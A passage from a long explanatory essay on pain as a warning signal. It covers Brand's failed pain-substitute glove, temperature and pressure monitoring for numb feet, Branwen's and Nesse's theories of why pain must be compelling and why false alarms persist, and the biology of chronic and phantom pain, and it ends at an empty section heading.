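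Brand gave up the project in about 1972, after five years and more than a million dollars. The expense and breakdowns were reason enough to stop, but he thought the fundamental weakness was that the patient could always bypass the system. *God's Astounding Laws of Nature* (Yancey, 2003) reprints a 1978 interview in which Brand says a useful version would need to have no off switch, or one the patient could not reach.

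The project does not establish this as firmly as the story of Charles suggests. Patients who ignore an alarm that often sounds for no reason may have noticed that it is weak evidence of danger. Brand does not say how many of the alarms were false, or whether Charles hurt his hand. His team never tried a shock that the wearer could not disconnect. Such a shock might have prevented injuries, or patients might have taken off the glove.

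### Insoles and thermometers

Another warning system at Carville was painless and worked better. Damaged tissue draws extra blood and becomes warm, often before the skin breaks. Brand bought a $40,000 thermograph, which displayed the temperature of a hand or foot in colour, accurate to within a quarter of a degree Celsius. Staff who saw a hot spot could put the limb in a splint or tell the patient to rest it.

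Not every patient acted on the warnings. José, a furniture salesman, looked at the white spot on the image of his smallest toe and agreed that his narrow shoe was pressing there. He still refused to wear orthopaedic shoes because he thought they might reveal his disease and get him dismissed. Over the next few years he lost most of his toes. Brand wrote that the machine's warning "lacked the compulsion of pain". Yet the hospital had carried out 27 amputations in the six years before its campaign against injuries, and it carried out none in the next few years. The campaign also included teaching and better wound care, so the thermograph was not the only reason for the drop. When a hot spot meant that a patient should stop raking grass, staff also worked with the patients' federation to find substitute jobs.

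In 1979 Bergtholdt, a co-author of Brand's, wrote that temperature checks had worked as a "pain substitute" for numb feet. Researchers have since tested this idea in people with diabetes. *Efficacy of at home monitoring of foot temperature for risk reduction* combines five randomised trials with 772 participants. The monitoring groups used a hand-held infrared thermometer at home to measure six or more places on each foot at least once a day. If a spot was more than 2.2°C warmer than the same spot on the other foot two days in a row, they were to walk less. Their risk of a foot ulcer was about half that of the comparison groups (relative risk 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.84). Three of the five trials had a high risk of bias, so the true benefit may be smaller.

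Measuring at least twelve spots every day takes persistence. Skafjeld, Iversen and colleagues (2015), in *A pilot study testing the feasibility of skin temperature monitoring*, added counselling because they thought earlier trials had neglected motivation. Another approach is to reduce the effort with a floor mat that measures foot temperature. *Ulcer metastasis* draws on a 34-week trial in which 129 people with past ulcers used such a mat.

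Pressure-sensing insoles come closer to Brand's sock. *Innovative intelligent insole system reduces diabetic foot ulcer recurrence at plantar sites* (Abbott, Chatwin and colleagues, 2019) describes an 18-month test in people with diabetes who had numb feet and had already had an ulcer. All participants wore insoles that recorded pressure, but only one of the two groups received alerts, as sounds, images and vibrations. Manchester Metropolitan University (2019), where the lead author worked, announced that the system had cut ulcer recurrence by 71 percent.

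That percentage is based on ten ulcers. *The efficacy of custom-made offloading devices for diabetic foot ulcer prevention* reports four in the group with alerts and six in the group without. The rate ratio was 0.29, much lower than four divided by six, because rates also depend on how long researchers observed each group. If the calculation used only ulcer counts and observation time, the group with alerts must have had about 2.3 times as much total observation time. The confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.93, so the data are compatible with reductions from 7 to 91 percent.

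People who used the system for at least 4.5 hours a day did even better, with a rate ratio of 0.14. But the researchers did not assign hours of use, and people who use the system more may also take better care of their feet in other ways.

*Stepping Forward*, a review of warning devices, describes 46 patients whose insoles recorded each episode of high pressure. The groups with and without alerts differed significantly only after 16 weeks. By then the people who received alerts had learned to shift their weight before an alert came. They seem to have acquired a habit rather than the immediate response to each signal that Brand had hoped for. The simulated floor layers had similarly remembered which tasks strained their knees.

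| Warning | What the patient had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds and lights from Brand's glove | Stop the task | Patients carried on |
| Shocks from Brand's glove | Stop the task | Charles disconnected the wire |
| Alerts from an insole | Shift weight or change stance | Less high pressure and probably fewer ulcers |
| Hot spot on a home thermometer | Walk less for a time | About half the risk of an ulcer |

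These trials contradict Brand's broader claim that a warning has to hurt before patients will heed it, but they do not show that a painless alert would have stopped Charles. Shifting weight from one foot to the other takes almost no effort, while heeding an alert would have meant leaving the motorcycle unrepaired. The trial participants had also agreed to take part in research on preventing ulcers, and most patients in ordinary care will be less committed. A warning that patients can dismiss can work if it is easy to heed and they trust it, but Brand's glove met neither condition.

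Some inventors have tried to restore a sensation instead of sounding an alarm. The shoe that McLeod describes converts pressure under the foot into tingling higher up the body, and wearers reportedly come to feel the tingling as if it were in the foot. They took shorter steps and put less pressure on their soles, but the trial to count their ulcers had not yet begun. The University of Cape Town's *Smart glove to help leprosy sufferers avert injury* (2013) announced a glove developed from Brand's that was being tested at a hospital in New Delhi, but gave no injury rates.

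### Feeling pain without minding it

José knew that his toe was in danger but was not moved to protect it. This is not surprising, since his knowledge came from a coloured image. But people with pain asymbolia feel the pain itself and are still not moved to protect themselves. Nagasako (2003) describes patients who perceive a painful stimulus without concern, do not pull away from it and may suffer burns with no noticeable reaction. At least one patient reacted unhappily to the stimulus but did not object when the examiner repeated it, which suggests that disliking a sensation does not guarantee an effort to stop it.

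Surgery can leave a person still feeling pain but no longer minding it. Brand met a British woman in Bombay who had suffered from severe vaginal pain for a decade. A surgeon at his hospital performed a lobotomy, cutting some of the connections between her frontal lobes and the rest of her brain. More than a year later, she told Brand that the pain was still agonising but that she did not mind it. Morphine can have a similar effect if a patient takes it after the pain has started.

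One man showed the opposite pattern after a stroke. He could no longer feel heat or locate it on one arm. When researchers applied enough heat to a spot on that arm, he became agitated and reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere in the limb, but he would not call it burning or even slight pain. Together, these cases suggest that detecting an injury and being driven to respond to it depend on partly separate processes in the brain.

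The evidence is only suggestive. There are few published cases of asymbolia, and a lobotomy affects much more than pain. Brand does not say whether the woman in Bombay became careless about cuts and burns. Nobody seems to have kept the record of injuries over several years that would be needed to show that not minding pain is as dangerous as not feeling it.

The shock made Charles act at once, but he could end it by disconnecting a wire instead of putting down the wrench. A person with healthy nerves who strains a hand on a bolt usually has to stop straining to get relief, so the easiest way to end the pain also protects the hand. Brand's device reproduced the unpleasantness of pain, but the wearer could get relief without protecting the hand.

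### Branwen's argument that planning must not be able to dismiss pain

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, uses the failure of Brand's glove to support a general theory of why pain hurts. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* starts with systems that learn from both fast and slow feedback. A company steers by internal measures such as its number of daily users, which give quick, detailed feedback but can be misleading. Bankruptcy gives slow, crude feedback that does not show which of the company's many decisions was to blame, but good internal measures cannot undo it. Branwen calls the fast feedback an inner loss and the slow feedback an outer loss, where a loss is a score that a learner tries to reduce.

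An animal's outer loss is death or failure to reproduce, and an individual cannot learn from its own death. Branwen proposes that the painfulness of pain stands in for this loss during life. It depends on the condition of skin, muscles and joints, and it counts against any plan that damages them, even if the animal expected the plan to do no damage.

Branwen tests the idea against a thought experiment by the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, who imagined a nervous system in which running across burning sand to reach water would feel good because it was the right thing to do. But the pleasure would depend on the plan. If there was no water, or the sand was hotter than expected, the runner could go on enjoying the run until it crippled him. Ordinary pain would keep giving him a reason to stop, even if he was sure the water was there.

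Suppose, for illustration, that Charles values loosening the bolt at 10 and expects 2 worth of damage to his hand, when the real damage would be 15. He expects to gain 8, so he goes ahead and ends up 5 worse off. If the task also caused pain that he counted as a loss of 9, he would expect to lose 1 and would stop. But if he can switch the pain off, he again expects to gain 8, because he still underestimates the damage, so disabling the warning looks safe to him too.

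On this account, pain need not always decide what people do. People go to the gym, accept vaccinations and have even cut off a trapped hand to survive. They can outweigh pain with a sufficiently important goal, but they still suffer it, and if the expected benefit never comes, that suffering gives them a reason to change their minds. Switching the pain off would also remove that reason.

The argument explains well why a removable warning is risky for someone who misjudges danger, but it is less convincing as a claim that people need a compulsory one. The boys in Vellore protected their fingers for a year through inspection and habit, and the patients with insoles responded to alerts they were free to ignore. Brand's glove is not a clear test either, because Branwen's theory and simple distrust of a faulty device both predict that patients would override it.

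### The cost of a warning that nobody can switch off

A warning that compels people to act can protect them, but the same compulsion is harmful when the warning is wrong. A person can ignore a faulty buzzer, but a false alarm that hurts and cannot be silenced will keep them from working, sleeping or moving for as long as it lasts. Branwen acknowledges this harm and names chronic pain as the main example. Brand also acknowledged it in the 1978 interview with Yancey, saying that the one legitimate complaint against pain was that people could not switch it off, but he guessed that less than 1 percent of pain was out of control in this way. He offered no data, and he had mostly treated patients who felt too little pain.

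Whether an off switch does more good than harm depends on when people use it. In the earlier invented example, 170 people had sharp ankle pain, of whom 80 were injured and 90 were not. If none of them can switch off the pain, all 170 rest, 90 of them needlessly. If they can, and 60 of the uninjured people and 20 of the injured do, then 60 people avoid a needless rest and 20 walk on an injured ankle. The switch is then worth having if walking on an injured ankle is less than three times as bad as resting a sound one. If people used the switch without knowing whether they were injured, so that half of each group did, 45 would avoid a needless rest and 40 would walk on an injured ankle. The switch would then be worth having only if walking on an injured ankle were less than about 1.1 times as bad as resting a sound one.

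An override is therefore most useful to people who know something about the injury that the signal does not reflect. As far as Brand's account shows, Charles had learned nothing new about his hand when he disconnected the wire. He wanted to finish the job. Brand gives a similar example of the basketball player Bob Gross, whose pain accurately reflected a bad ankle injury. A team doctor injected a painkiller into the ankle so that he could play. During the game a bone in the ankle snapped loudly enough for the arena to hear, and Gross ran the length of the court twice before he collapsed.

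The body can override its own warnings, as it did in the wounded soldiers who reported no pain, but they did not choose this and could not have done it just to finish a task. This suggests a warning that can be overridden, but only on separate evidence and not by the person who is in a hurry. Brand relied on such evidence when he felt a patient's foot for warmth and, if a hot spot persisted, took an X-ray to see whether the bone had cracked. A clear X-ray could justify letting the patient walk again, but wanting to get back to work was not enough. The method depends on an examination that can settle whether the patient is injured, and in some chronic pain the examination finds nothing wrong and the pain continues anyway.

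## Why natural selection favours false alarms

Doctors routinely use drugs to block pain, fever and cough, usually without harm to the patient. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse took this as a sign that the body produces these defences more often than it needs to, and wondered why natural selection had not made them less frequent. He calculated how often a well-designed defence should go off unnecessarily, and recalls, "I could not at first believe my calculations." He named the result the smoke detector principle, because people accept false alarms from burnt toast to have a detector that will also respond to a fire.

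The principle implies that some pain without injury is normal. It explains less well why some pain lasts for years regardless of the state of the tissues, and biologists disagree about why so many people have such pain.

### Deriving the threshold

An animal hears a noise that might come from a predator. Running away costs C whether or not a predator is there. Staying costs nothing if the noise is harmless and L if it is not. If p is the probability of danger, staying costs p × L on average, so running is the better choice when

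C < p × L, or p > C / L.

With C = 1 and L = 100, the animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 percent. Suppose it hears 100 noises, each with a 2 percent chance of being a predator. Running from all of them leads to a total loss of 100, while ignoring them all leads to an average loss of 200. About 98 of the 100 escapes are unnecessary, but the animal can't tell which. At the 1 percent threshold, about 99 in 100 are unnecessary, and the average loss is the same whether the animal always runs or never does.

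Nesse (2018) uses the same ratio in *The smoke detector principle*, where an escape uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, and concludes that 99 percent of responses will be false alarms. This applies only to cues right at the threshold. The animal also runs from louder noises, which are more likely to come from a predator, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. Nesse calculates that share for several cases in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*. He assumes that the strengths of harmless and dangerous cues each follow a bell curve, with the curve for dangerous cues shifted upwards.

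| Loss ÷ cost of responding | Cues that are dangerous | Distance between curves (standard deviations) | Dangers missed | Harmless cues that trigger a response | Responses that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 1.4% | 58% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 0.0004% | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 0.04% | 91% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 0.07% | 21% | 65% |

Nesse writes that clearer cues help only a little and that animals still respond to 91 percent of harmless cues. His own assumptions give a rate of about 21 percent, which is also the rate needed to produce his figure of 65 percent. Clearer cues therefore prevent most needless escapes, although false alarms still outnumber correct ones.

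The rule for running or staying leaves out that pain also varies in strength. Nesse points out that a little pain is enough to stop most harmful movements, and that doubling it would not double the protection. In his graded model, the harm caused by a defence rises steadily with its strength, while the harm from the threat falls steeply at first and then levels off. With his formulas, a defence three units too weak adds about five times as much to the total harm as one three units too strong. If a body can't produce exactly the best level, a slightly strong defence is therefore better than a slightly weak one. For fever the reverse can be true, because a very high temperature may cause seizures.

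### When the assumptions fail

The rule applies only if the response prevents all the harm. If resting an injured ankle prevents only half the harm, the benefit is L/2 and the threshold doubles to 2 percent. If rest prevents less than 1 percent of the harm, it does more harm than good even when the injury is certain.

The rule also assumes that the losses are known. An animal can manage with a threshold based on average losses, but the threshold will be wrong if the real losses differ from the ones that shaped it. A day of rest does little harm to someone with a full larder and much more to someone who has to find food. If C rises from 1 to 20, the threshold rises from 1 percent to 20 percent. Losses also add up over time. Losing 1 to a day of rest is worthwhile if it removes a 2 percent chance of losing 100, but a hundred days of rest against the same risk lose 100 to prevent an expected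 loss of 2.

Finally, the rule treats each decision as separate from the next. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) models an animal that uses one unit of food in each period and gains two if it forages. It dies if its reserves run out or if it forages while a predator is there, and it can reproduce once it has ten units. In this model, the animal does best to flee less readily where predators are common, the opposite of what the simple rule implies. Fleeing uses up food and leaves the predators where they were, so the animal still has to forage later, when it is hungrier.

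The simple prediction holds again if the danger is likely to pass soon. If animals also face a constant risk of death from other causes, such as disease, they should become more cautious as predators go from rare to fairly common, but bolder again when predators are very common.

These results change how the threshold should respond to danger, but they don't make false alarms a mistake. In one of Trimmer and colleagues' examples, an animal has about a 90 percent chance of reproducing if it feeds safely, 86 percent if it flees, and none if a predator catches it, so it should flee whenever the chance that a predator is present exceeds about 5 percent. Caution has an added benefit after an injury, because rest often heals a sprain, whereas hiding does not remove predators. This benefit shrinks as the sprain heals.

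### Useful false alarms and uninformative ones

Suppose that 1 noise in 10,000 comes from a predator. One alarm sounds only at suspicious noises, 1 in 100 of which comes from a predator, so it raises the odds of a predator about 100-fold (a likelihood ratio of about 100). Another alarm sounds at every noise, so it doesn't change the odds (a likelihood ratio of 1). When they sound, the first is wrong 99 percent of the time and the second 99.99 percent, so the proportion of false alarms barely distinguishes a very informative signal from a useless one.

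Responding all the time can also be right, even without any information. When half of all noises come from predators and failing to flee a predator does 1,000 times as much harm as fleeing, Nesse's ideal animal runs from 99 percent of harmless noises, so whether it runs is almost no guide to whether a predator is there. Running is still correct, because danger was already likely before the animal heard anything. Similarly, people wear seat belts on every journey because doing so takes little effort. Constant pain after an injury has healed is harder to defend in this way, because the chance of an injury has fallen but the pain does as much harm as before.

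### Injured squid and hungry fish

Nesse could not find measurements of the two curves that his calculations assume. Seymour, Crook and Chen point out in *Post-injury pain and behaviour* that direct tests of whether a lasting response to injury helps an animal survive are also uncommon. Robyn Crook and colleagues published one of these tests in 2014, using longfin inshore squid and a natural predator, the black sea bass.

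*Pain's Benefit to Squid May Hold Clues to Chronic Human Pain* (Lee, 2014) describes how researchers cut the tip off one arm of each of 36 squid, a minor injury common in the wild. Sixteen of these squid first received an anaesthetic that kept them from registering the injury for about six hours. Another 36 squid were left uninjured, and 16 of them also received the anaesthetic. The survival figures below are approximate and combine Lee's with those that NeuroDojo (2014), a biology blog, took from the study's main graph.

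| Group | Number of squid | Survived the fish |
|---|---|---|
| Uninjured | 20 | About 75% |
| Uninjured, anaesthetic | 16 | About 75% |
| Injured | 20 | 45–50% |
| Injured, anaesthetic | 16 | 25% or less |

The fish preferred to attack injured squid, although losing an arm tip has no lasting effect on how a squid moves. In *Persistent nociceptor hyperactivity as a painful evolutionary adaptation*, Walters, Crook and colleagues explain why injured squid were more likely to die if they had been given an anaesthetic. Squid injured without it began to escape sooner than uninjured squid, but squid injured under it did not. The anaesthetic alone cannot account for the deaths, because uninjured squid that received it did well.

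Sensitisation therefore seems to have offset up to half of the drop in survival caused by the injury. *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* describes an earlier experiment that helps to explain how. Squid with an injured arm reacted more strongly for at least two days, and the largest change was in their response to the sight of an approaching object, before it touched them. They were also more likely to join a school when they detected signs of a predator.

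The groups were small. The percentages correspond to about 9 survivors out of 20 and 3 or 4 out of 16, and a gap that large would arise by chance at least 15 percent of the time if sensitisation made no difference. The earlier escapes make the result more convincing than the survival figures alone.

The experiment also covers only the first hours after an injury. It did not measure how many meals the squid missed because of their extra vigilance, or whether sensitisation would still help a squid after it had healed. The researchers did not claim that squid feel pain.

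If the explanation is right, lasting sensitisation tracks how vulnerable an animal is to attack as well as whether its tissues are damaged. An animal that has lost a limb is still slow, and so vulnerable, after the wound has closed. Pain that outlasts healing may therefore be a correct warning about predators even though it is a false alarm about tissue damage.

### How pain can lower its own threshold

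With a fixed alarm threshold, an animal could not adjust its responses to what it learns about its surroundings. Nesse argues that the threshold should rise when a cue repeatedly proves harmless and fall after each attack or narrow escape, because such events suggest that danger is common or that the animal's defences are inadequate.

Parasites may be another reason for adjusting sensitivity to pain. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens* (Lozo, Aktipis and Alcock, 2025) reviews organisms that interfere with pain for their own benefit. The saliva of one mosquito blocks a receptor on nociceptors, and the leprosy bacterium survives better because of the nerve damage that numbs hands and feet. *Streptococcus pyogenes* does the opposite, causing severe pain that suppresses the immune response. These organisms all exploit a proxy signal, and Lozo and colleagues suggest that hosts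 may gain some protection by changing their sensitivity to it.

Nesse and Schulkin think that adjustable thresholds also make people vulnerable to chronic pain. Pain from an injury lowers the threshold, so milder stimuli then hurt too, and each new pain lowers the threshold further. Because pain is both the system's output and one of the inputs that set its sensitivity, this process can continue without another injury.

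Whether pain becomes permanent depends on how much each painful episode lowers the threshold for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each episode causes half an extra episode on average. One injury then leads to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two episodes in total. If each episode causes 0.9 more, the total is ten. If each causes one or more, the total grows without limit. A small increase in this feedback can therefore turn a long recovery into permanent pain.

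As with the more sensitive ankles, the falling threshold also makes the signal less informative. With Nesse's two curves set two standard deviations apart, a threshold one standard deviation above the average harmless cue gives a likelihood ratio of 5.3. Lowering the threshold to that average reduces the ratio to 2.0. Lowering it by another two standard deviations reduces the ratio to 1.02, because the alarm then sounds for nearly all cues, even though the cues themselves are as informative as before.

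Nesse's example of runaway feedback is panic disorder. People who have had a panic attack tend to react as if they had met a real danger, and become more prone to further attacks. Many then stay at home, and when they do go out, a slight cue can set off another attack. Long exposure to a feared situation reliably cures simple phobias, while brief exposure does not.

There is less evidence for the same loop in chronic pain. Nesse and Schulkin speculate that natural selection produced brakes to stop it, and that chronic pain may begin when these brakes fail or drugs disrupt them. They cite an experiment in which repeated doses of morphine prolonged pain after surgery in rats, though this effect could have other causes. They also note that researchers have studied how sensitisation starts much more than how it stops.

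### Why natural selection has not removed persistent pain

Feedback may explain how pain persists. Walters and colleagues argue that in some cases natural selection favoured persistent activity in nociceptors because it keeps a weakened animal vigilant. Besides the squid, they cite an experiment in which mice with a lasting nerve injury were more likely than healthy mice to take a long route to food when the short one smelled of fox urine. The experiment did not test whether this caution kept them alive.

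Comparisons between species provide indirect support. Naked mole-rats live underground, where predators are less of a threat, and have unusually few nociceptors in their skin. Acid does not hurt them, because it blocks their version of Nav1.7, the channel that is missing in the Pakistani families. The receptor for nerve growth factor, which is faulty in people with NTRK1 insensitivity, works only weakly in mole-rats. These traits fit the idea that animals with less to fear from predators need less lasting pain, but nobody has directly tested whether injury leaves mole-rats with overactive nociceptors. Fruit flies complicate the comparison, because losing a leg makes them quicker to jump away from heat for at least three weeks, through changes in the central nervous system rather than in their surviving nociceptors.

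Persistent pain could instead be a by-product of abilities that are useful in other ways, such as learning from injury. The clearest case is the chronic pain that follows spinal cord injury. *Nociceptors as chronic drivers of pain and hyperreflexia after spinal cord injury* points out that mammals almost always die of such an injury without medical care, so natural selection can hardly have favoured this pain. The paper proposes that the injury triggers a state that evolved to protect animals after severe damage elsewhere in the body. If so, the pain is a by-product of a mechanism that is adaptive after other injuries, such as the loss of a limb.

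Walters and colleagues doubt that the nociceptor changes are merely a by-product, because several electrical properties of the cells change together, all in the direction that makes the cells fire spontaneously. They think this coordination suggests a function, but accept that the changes could still be pathological. Their argument is about the mechanism's evolutionary origin, so it does not show that a particular patient benefits from it.

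Another possibility is that natural selection acts too weakly late in life to remove the problem. Genes that help the young can spread even if they cause harm in old age, after most people have had their children. Nesse and Schulkin use this reasoning to explain ageing in general, and it could explain why worn joints hurt. It doesn't explain chronic pain in children, which Williams (2023) also discusses in *Pain*. However, selection against excessive pain may be weak at any age if such pain reduces the number of surviving children a person has less than insensitivity does. Nesse and Schulkin say this is why disorders of excessive pain are far more common than disorders of too little pain. They also report that about 40 percent of the variation in pain sensitivity is genetic, so natural selection has had differences to act on.

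According to the mismatch explanation, modern conditions prolong pain. An injured animal that must feed itself has to move before long, and movement activates pathways that reduce pain. Williams describes the hypothesis that people who receive food and shelter from others can stay inactive for much longer, which may prolong their pain. In rodents, even forced exercise reduces sensitisation and pain, and there is some evidence of the same effect in people. But exercise might help whatever the pain's evolutionary origin, so this is weak evidence for the mismatch explanation.

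According to a Chartered Society of Physiotherapy report of a talk by Williams, researchers have documented chronic pain in farm animals, pets and zoo animals but not in wild ones. Williams acknowledged that it may exist in the wild but be unrecorded. A wild animal disabled by pain might also die before researchers could study it.

Seymour and colleagues argue instead that long rest can benefit an animal if its group feeds and protects it, so persistent pain that enforces rest may be a normal part of recovery in social species. They also warn that protective behaviour can hide evidence that an injury has healed. Both accounts predict longer pain where help is available, but they differ on whether the extra rest aids or delays recovery. Studies of hunter-gatherers, which Nesse and Schulkin recommend, could help decide between them, because these groups also care for their injured but are far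 more active.

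## Chronic pain without continuing injury

Doctors call pain chronic based only on how long it has lasted, whatever its cause. The term covers a woman with an arthritic hip, a man whose diabetes has damaged the nerves in his feet, and someone with a sore back but nothing wrong that examinations can find. The first two have a continuing cause for their pain. The third may have none, or one that the examinations missed, and it is often hard to tell which.

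### Nociceptive, neuropathic and nociplastic pain

Pain specialists classify pain by its source. In nociceptive pain, nociceptors respond to actual or threatened damage in tissue other than nerves. Arthritis causes this kind of pain, and so can endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it. Neuropathic pain comes from damage or disease in the parts of the nervous system that carry sensation. *Exposure-based Interventions for Chronic Pain and Bodily Symptoms* gives painful diabetic neuropathy and spinal cord injury as examples. In nociplastic pain, a category the IASP added in 2017, the nervous system processes nociceptive signals abnormally, and there is no clear evidence that tissue damage or nerve disease causes the pain. Doctors usually put fibromyalgia and much chronic back pain in this category.

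Clinicians diagnose nociplastic pain partly by not finding the evidence of a cause that a diagnosis of nociceptive or neuropathic pain requires, so a better test can change a patient's diagnosis. Many patients have more than one kind of pain. For example, an arthritic knee can sensitise the nervous system until the knee hurts more than the state of the joint explains.

An arthritic knee hurts because something is wrong with the knee. Diabetes can make a foot feel as if it were on fire by damaging the nerves in it. Nothing is burning the foot, but the pain still reflects a real problem there. After a spinal cord injury, a person's legs can hurt even though nothing is wrong with them, because the damage is in the cord. In nociplastic pain, the painful body part may also be healthy, but no known damage elsewhere explains the pain.

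Nearly one in four American adults had chronic pain in 2023, the most recent U.S. figure (EconoTimes, *U.S. Chronic Pain Affected Nearly One in Four Adults in 2023*). Ramne and Sensinger cite an estimate of more than 30 percent of people worldwide. Such surveys ask people whether they hurt but don't examine them, so they can't show how much chronic pain lacks a continuing cause. Back pain is the most common type. Doctors cannot identify a definite cause outside the brain and spinal cord in about 85 percent of back pain cases, according to Ashar, Gordon and colleagues (2021) in *Effect of Pain Reprocessing Therapy vs Placebo and Usual Care*. Some of those patients presumably have such a cause that nobody has found.

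A year after an operation to open the chest or remove a breast, 30 to 50 percent of patients still report pain (Mabou Tagne, Fotio and colleagues, 2025, *Metabolic reprogramming in the spinal cord drives the transition to pain chronicity*). The wound has healed by then, but both operations can cut or stretch nerves, so some of this pain is neuropathic.

### How sensitisation develops

Sensitisation begins in the injured tissue, where damaged cells and immune cells release substances that make nociceptors fire more easily. This stage usually fades as the tissue heals. Longer-lasting changes can follow in the dorsal horn of the spinal cord, where nociceptors pass on their signal.

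An impulse arriving there releases glutamate, which briefly excites the next neuron. That neuron also has a second type of glutamate receptor, the NMDA receptor, but a magnesium ion blocks it at resting voltage. A steady stream of impulses, unlike occasional ones, raises the voltage for long enough to dislodge the magnesium. Calcium then flows into the neuron and activates enzymes that make the synapse more responsive, so the same impulse has a larger effect than it did before the injury.

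Inhibition can also weaken. Some dorsal horn neurons release chemicals that hold their neighbours' voltage down, mainly by letting chloride in. This works only if the receiving neuron keeps its internal chloride low, and after a nerve injury it can lose the molecular pump that removes chloride.

Weaker inhibition allows light touch to hurt. The fibres that carry touch have indirect connections to the pain pathway, which inhibition normally suppresses. Suppose, for illustration, that a dorsal horn neuron fires when its net input reaches 10. A pinch supplies 14, a touch supplies 6, and inhibition subtracts 3 from each. The neuron fires for the pinch, with a net input of 11, but not for the touch, with a net input of 3. If the synapses double in strength and inhibition falls to 1, a touch produces 12 − 1, or 11, and the neuron would respond to it just as it previously did to a pinch.

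Torebjörk, Lundberg and LaMotte (1992) showed this change in people, in *Central changes in processing of mechanoreceptive input in capsaicin-induced secondary hyperalgesia in humans*. They stimulated touch fibres electrically through a fine needle in the nerve, which volunteers felt as a painless touch on a patch of skin. They then injected capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, so that the tender area around the injection included that patch. The same stimulation now hurt until the tenderness wore off. Because it bypassed the nerve endings in the skin, the change must have taken place further along the pathway.

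Pain spreads for a similar reason. Neurons in the dorsal horn receive weak input from skin around the area they mainly serve, and that input can make them fire once they become more excitable. Sensitivity can also reach the other side of the body. Mabou Tagne and colleagues injected formalin, an irritant, into one hind paw of each mouse. Over the next three weeks, both hind paws were unusually sensitive to pressure and heat, although the second was uninjured.

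Cells in the spinal cord have to make new proteins and fats to build stronger connections, and the formalin switched on a chemical pathway that controls this growth. Drugs that blocked the pathway on days two to four after the injection prevented the lasting sensitivity. In another experiment, mice received a dose of formalin too small to have lasting effects, along with a drug that stops cells from recycling their own components. These mice developed lasting sensitivity on both sides, but mice given only the drug did not. How long an injury's effects last can therefore depend on what happens in the spinal cord over a few days, as well as on how bad the injury is.

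The mouse experiments are a limited model of patients' pain. Three weeks is short compared with years of back pain, and the researchers measured how readily the animals responded, not what they felt. A special diet that prevented lasting sensitivity after formalin, nerve injury and a surgical cut did not work when the pain came from an immune reaction, so not all persistent pain develops in the same way.

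### Worn discs in people without back pain

If back pain closely tracked the condition of the spine, people without pain would have mostly normal scans. *Systematic Literature Review of Imaging Features of Spinal Degeneration in Asymptomatic Populations* (Brinjikji, Luetmer and colleagues, 2015) combined 33 studies of 3,110 people with no history of back pain and used a statistical model to estimate how common each finding is at a given age.

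| Finding in people without back pain | Age 20 | Age 40 | Age 60 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc degeneration | 37% | 68% | 88% | 96% |
| Disc bulge | 30% | 50% | 69% | 84% |
| Disc protrusion | 29% | 33% | 38% | 43% |
| Tear in the outer ring of a disc | 19% | 22% | 25% | 29% |
| Degeneration of the small joints of the spine | 4% | 18% | 50% | 83% |
| One vertebra slipped forward over another | 3% | 8% | 23% | 50% |

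Most 60-year-olds without back pain have degenerated discs much like those of 60-year-olds who have both back pain and a degenerated disc. Doctors have often blamed such discs for a patient's pain and operated on them, sometimes without relieving the pain.

The table leaves out people in pain, so it does not show that discs are irrelevant. *MRI Findings of Disc Degeneration* (Brinjikji, Diehn and colleagues, 2015) used 14 studies to compare adults aged 50 or under with and without back pain. Disc degeneration appeared in 57 percent of those with pain and 34 percent of those without. In a group of 100 people with back pain and 100 without, 91 would therefore have a degenerated disc, and 57 of those 91, or 63 percent, would be in pain. Knowing that someone in this group has a degenerated disc raises the estimated chance that they are in pain only slightly, from 50 to 63 percent. Protrusions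 were somewhat more informative, appearing in 42 percent of people with pain and 19 percent of those without. Severe herniation, in which disc material pushes further out, was rarer but more informative, at 7 percent and 2 percent.

The figures for bulging discs are less trustworthy. In the comparison of people with and without pain, only 6 percent of the pain-free group had one, but the table lists 30 percent even for 20-year-olds. The comparison included only three studies of bulges, and radiologists agree only moderately when reading these scans.

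A degenerated disc in a person without pain also doesn't necessarily mean that pain failed to signal an injury. Some degeneration may be as harmless as grey hair. In *Physiological Ageing of the Lumbar Intervertebral Disc Based on Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, de Vries, Caelers and colleagues (2025) write that imaging cannot yet separate normal ageing of a disc from disease. The scans show that back pain tracks the visible shape of the spine poorly. It is harder to say how well pain tracks harm to the spine, because nobody has a reliable independent measure of that harm.

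### Wounds that do not hurt yet, and limbs that are gone

Emergency injuries are a clearer case of damage without pain, because a cut or a fracture is undoubtedly an injury. The wounded soldiers Beecher questioned had reason to feel relieved, since a serious wound could take them away from the fighting. Civilians have no such reason, but *Acute pain in an emergency clinic* (Melzack, Wall and Ty, 1982) reports that 37 percent of 138 alert hospital patients had felt no pain at the time of injury. The study excluded anyone with a life-threatening injury. Among patients whose injuries were confined to the skin, 53 percent had felt no pain at first, compared with 28 percent of those with deeper injuries. Most of the patients who felt no pain at first began to hurt within an hour. That delay may do little harm to someone who needs the hour to reach safety, but people born without pain never get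 the warning at all.

After an amputation, many people feel pain in the limb they have lost. A missing hand cannot be injured, so pain felt there is a false signal of injury. For years most researchers thought that this pain arose in the brain, as areas that once served the limb reorganised. In *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain*, Vaso, Adahan and colleagues (2014) tested whether it comes instead from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. They applied a local anaesthetic to the spinal fluid, or to the clusters of nerve cells beside the spine that once served the limb, in 31 amputees. The phantom pain quickly disappeared and came back as the anaesthetic wore off, while control injections had no effect.

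These cells lost the ends of their fibres in the amputation but seem to have kept firing. If so, phantom limb pain is not the clear example of pain without nociception that van Strien and Hollmann take it to be. The brain would be receiving input from damaged nerves and attributing it to the hand, where impulses in those nerves used to come from. The anaesthetic's effect does not rule out a contribution from the brain, because silencing the nerves would also stop the pain if the brain were greatly amplifying a small amount of input.

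### Pain reprocessing therapy

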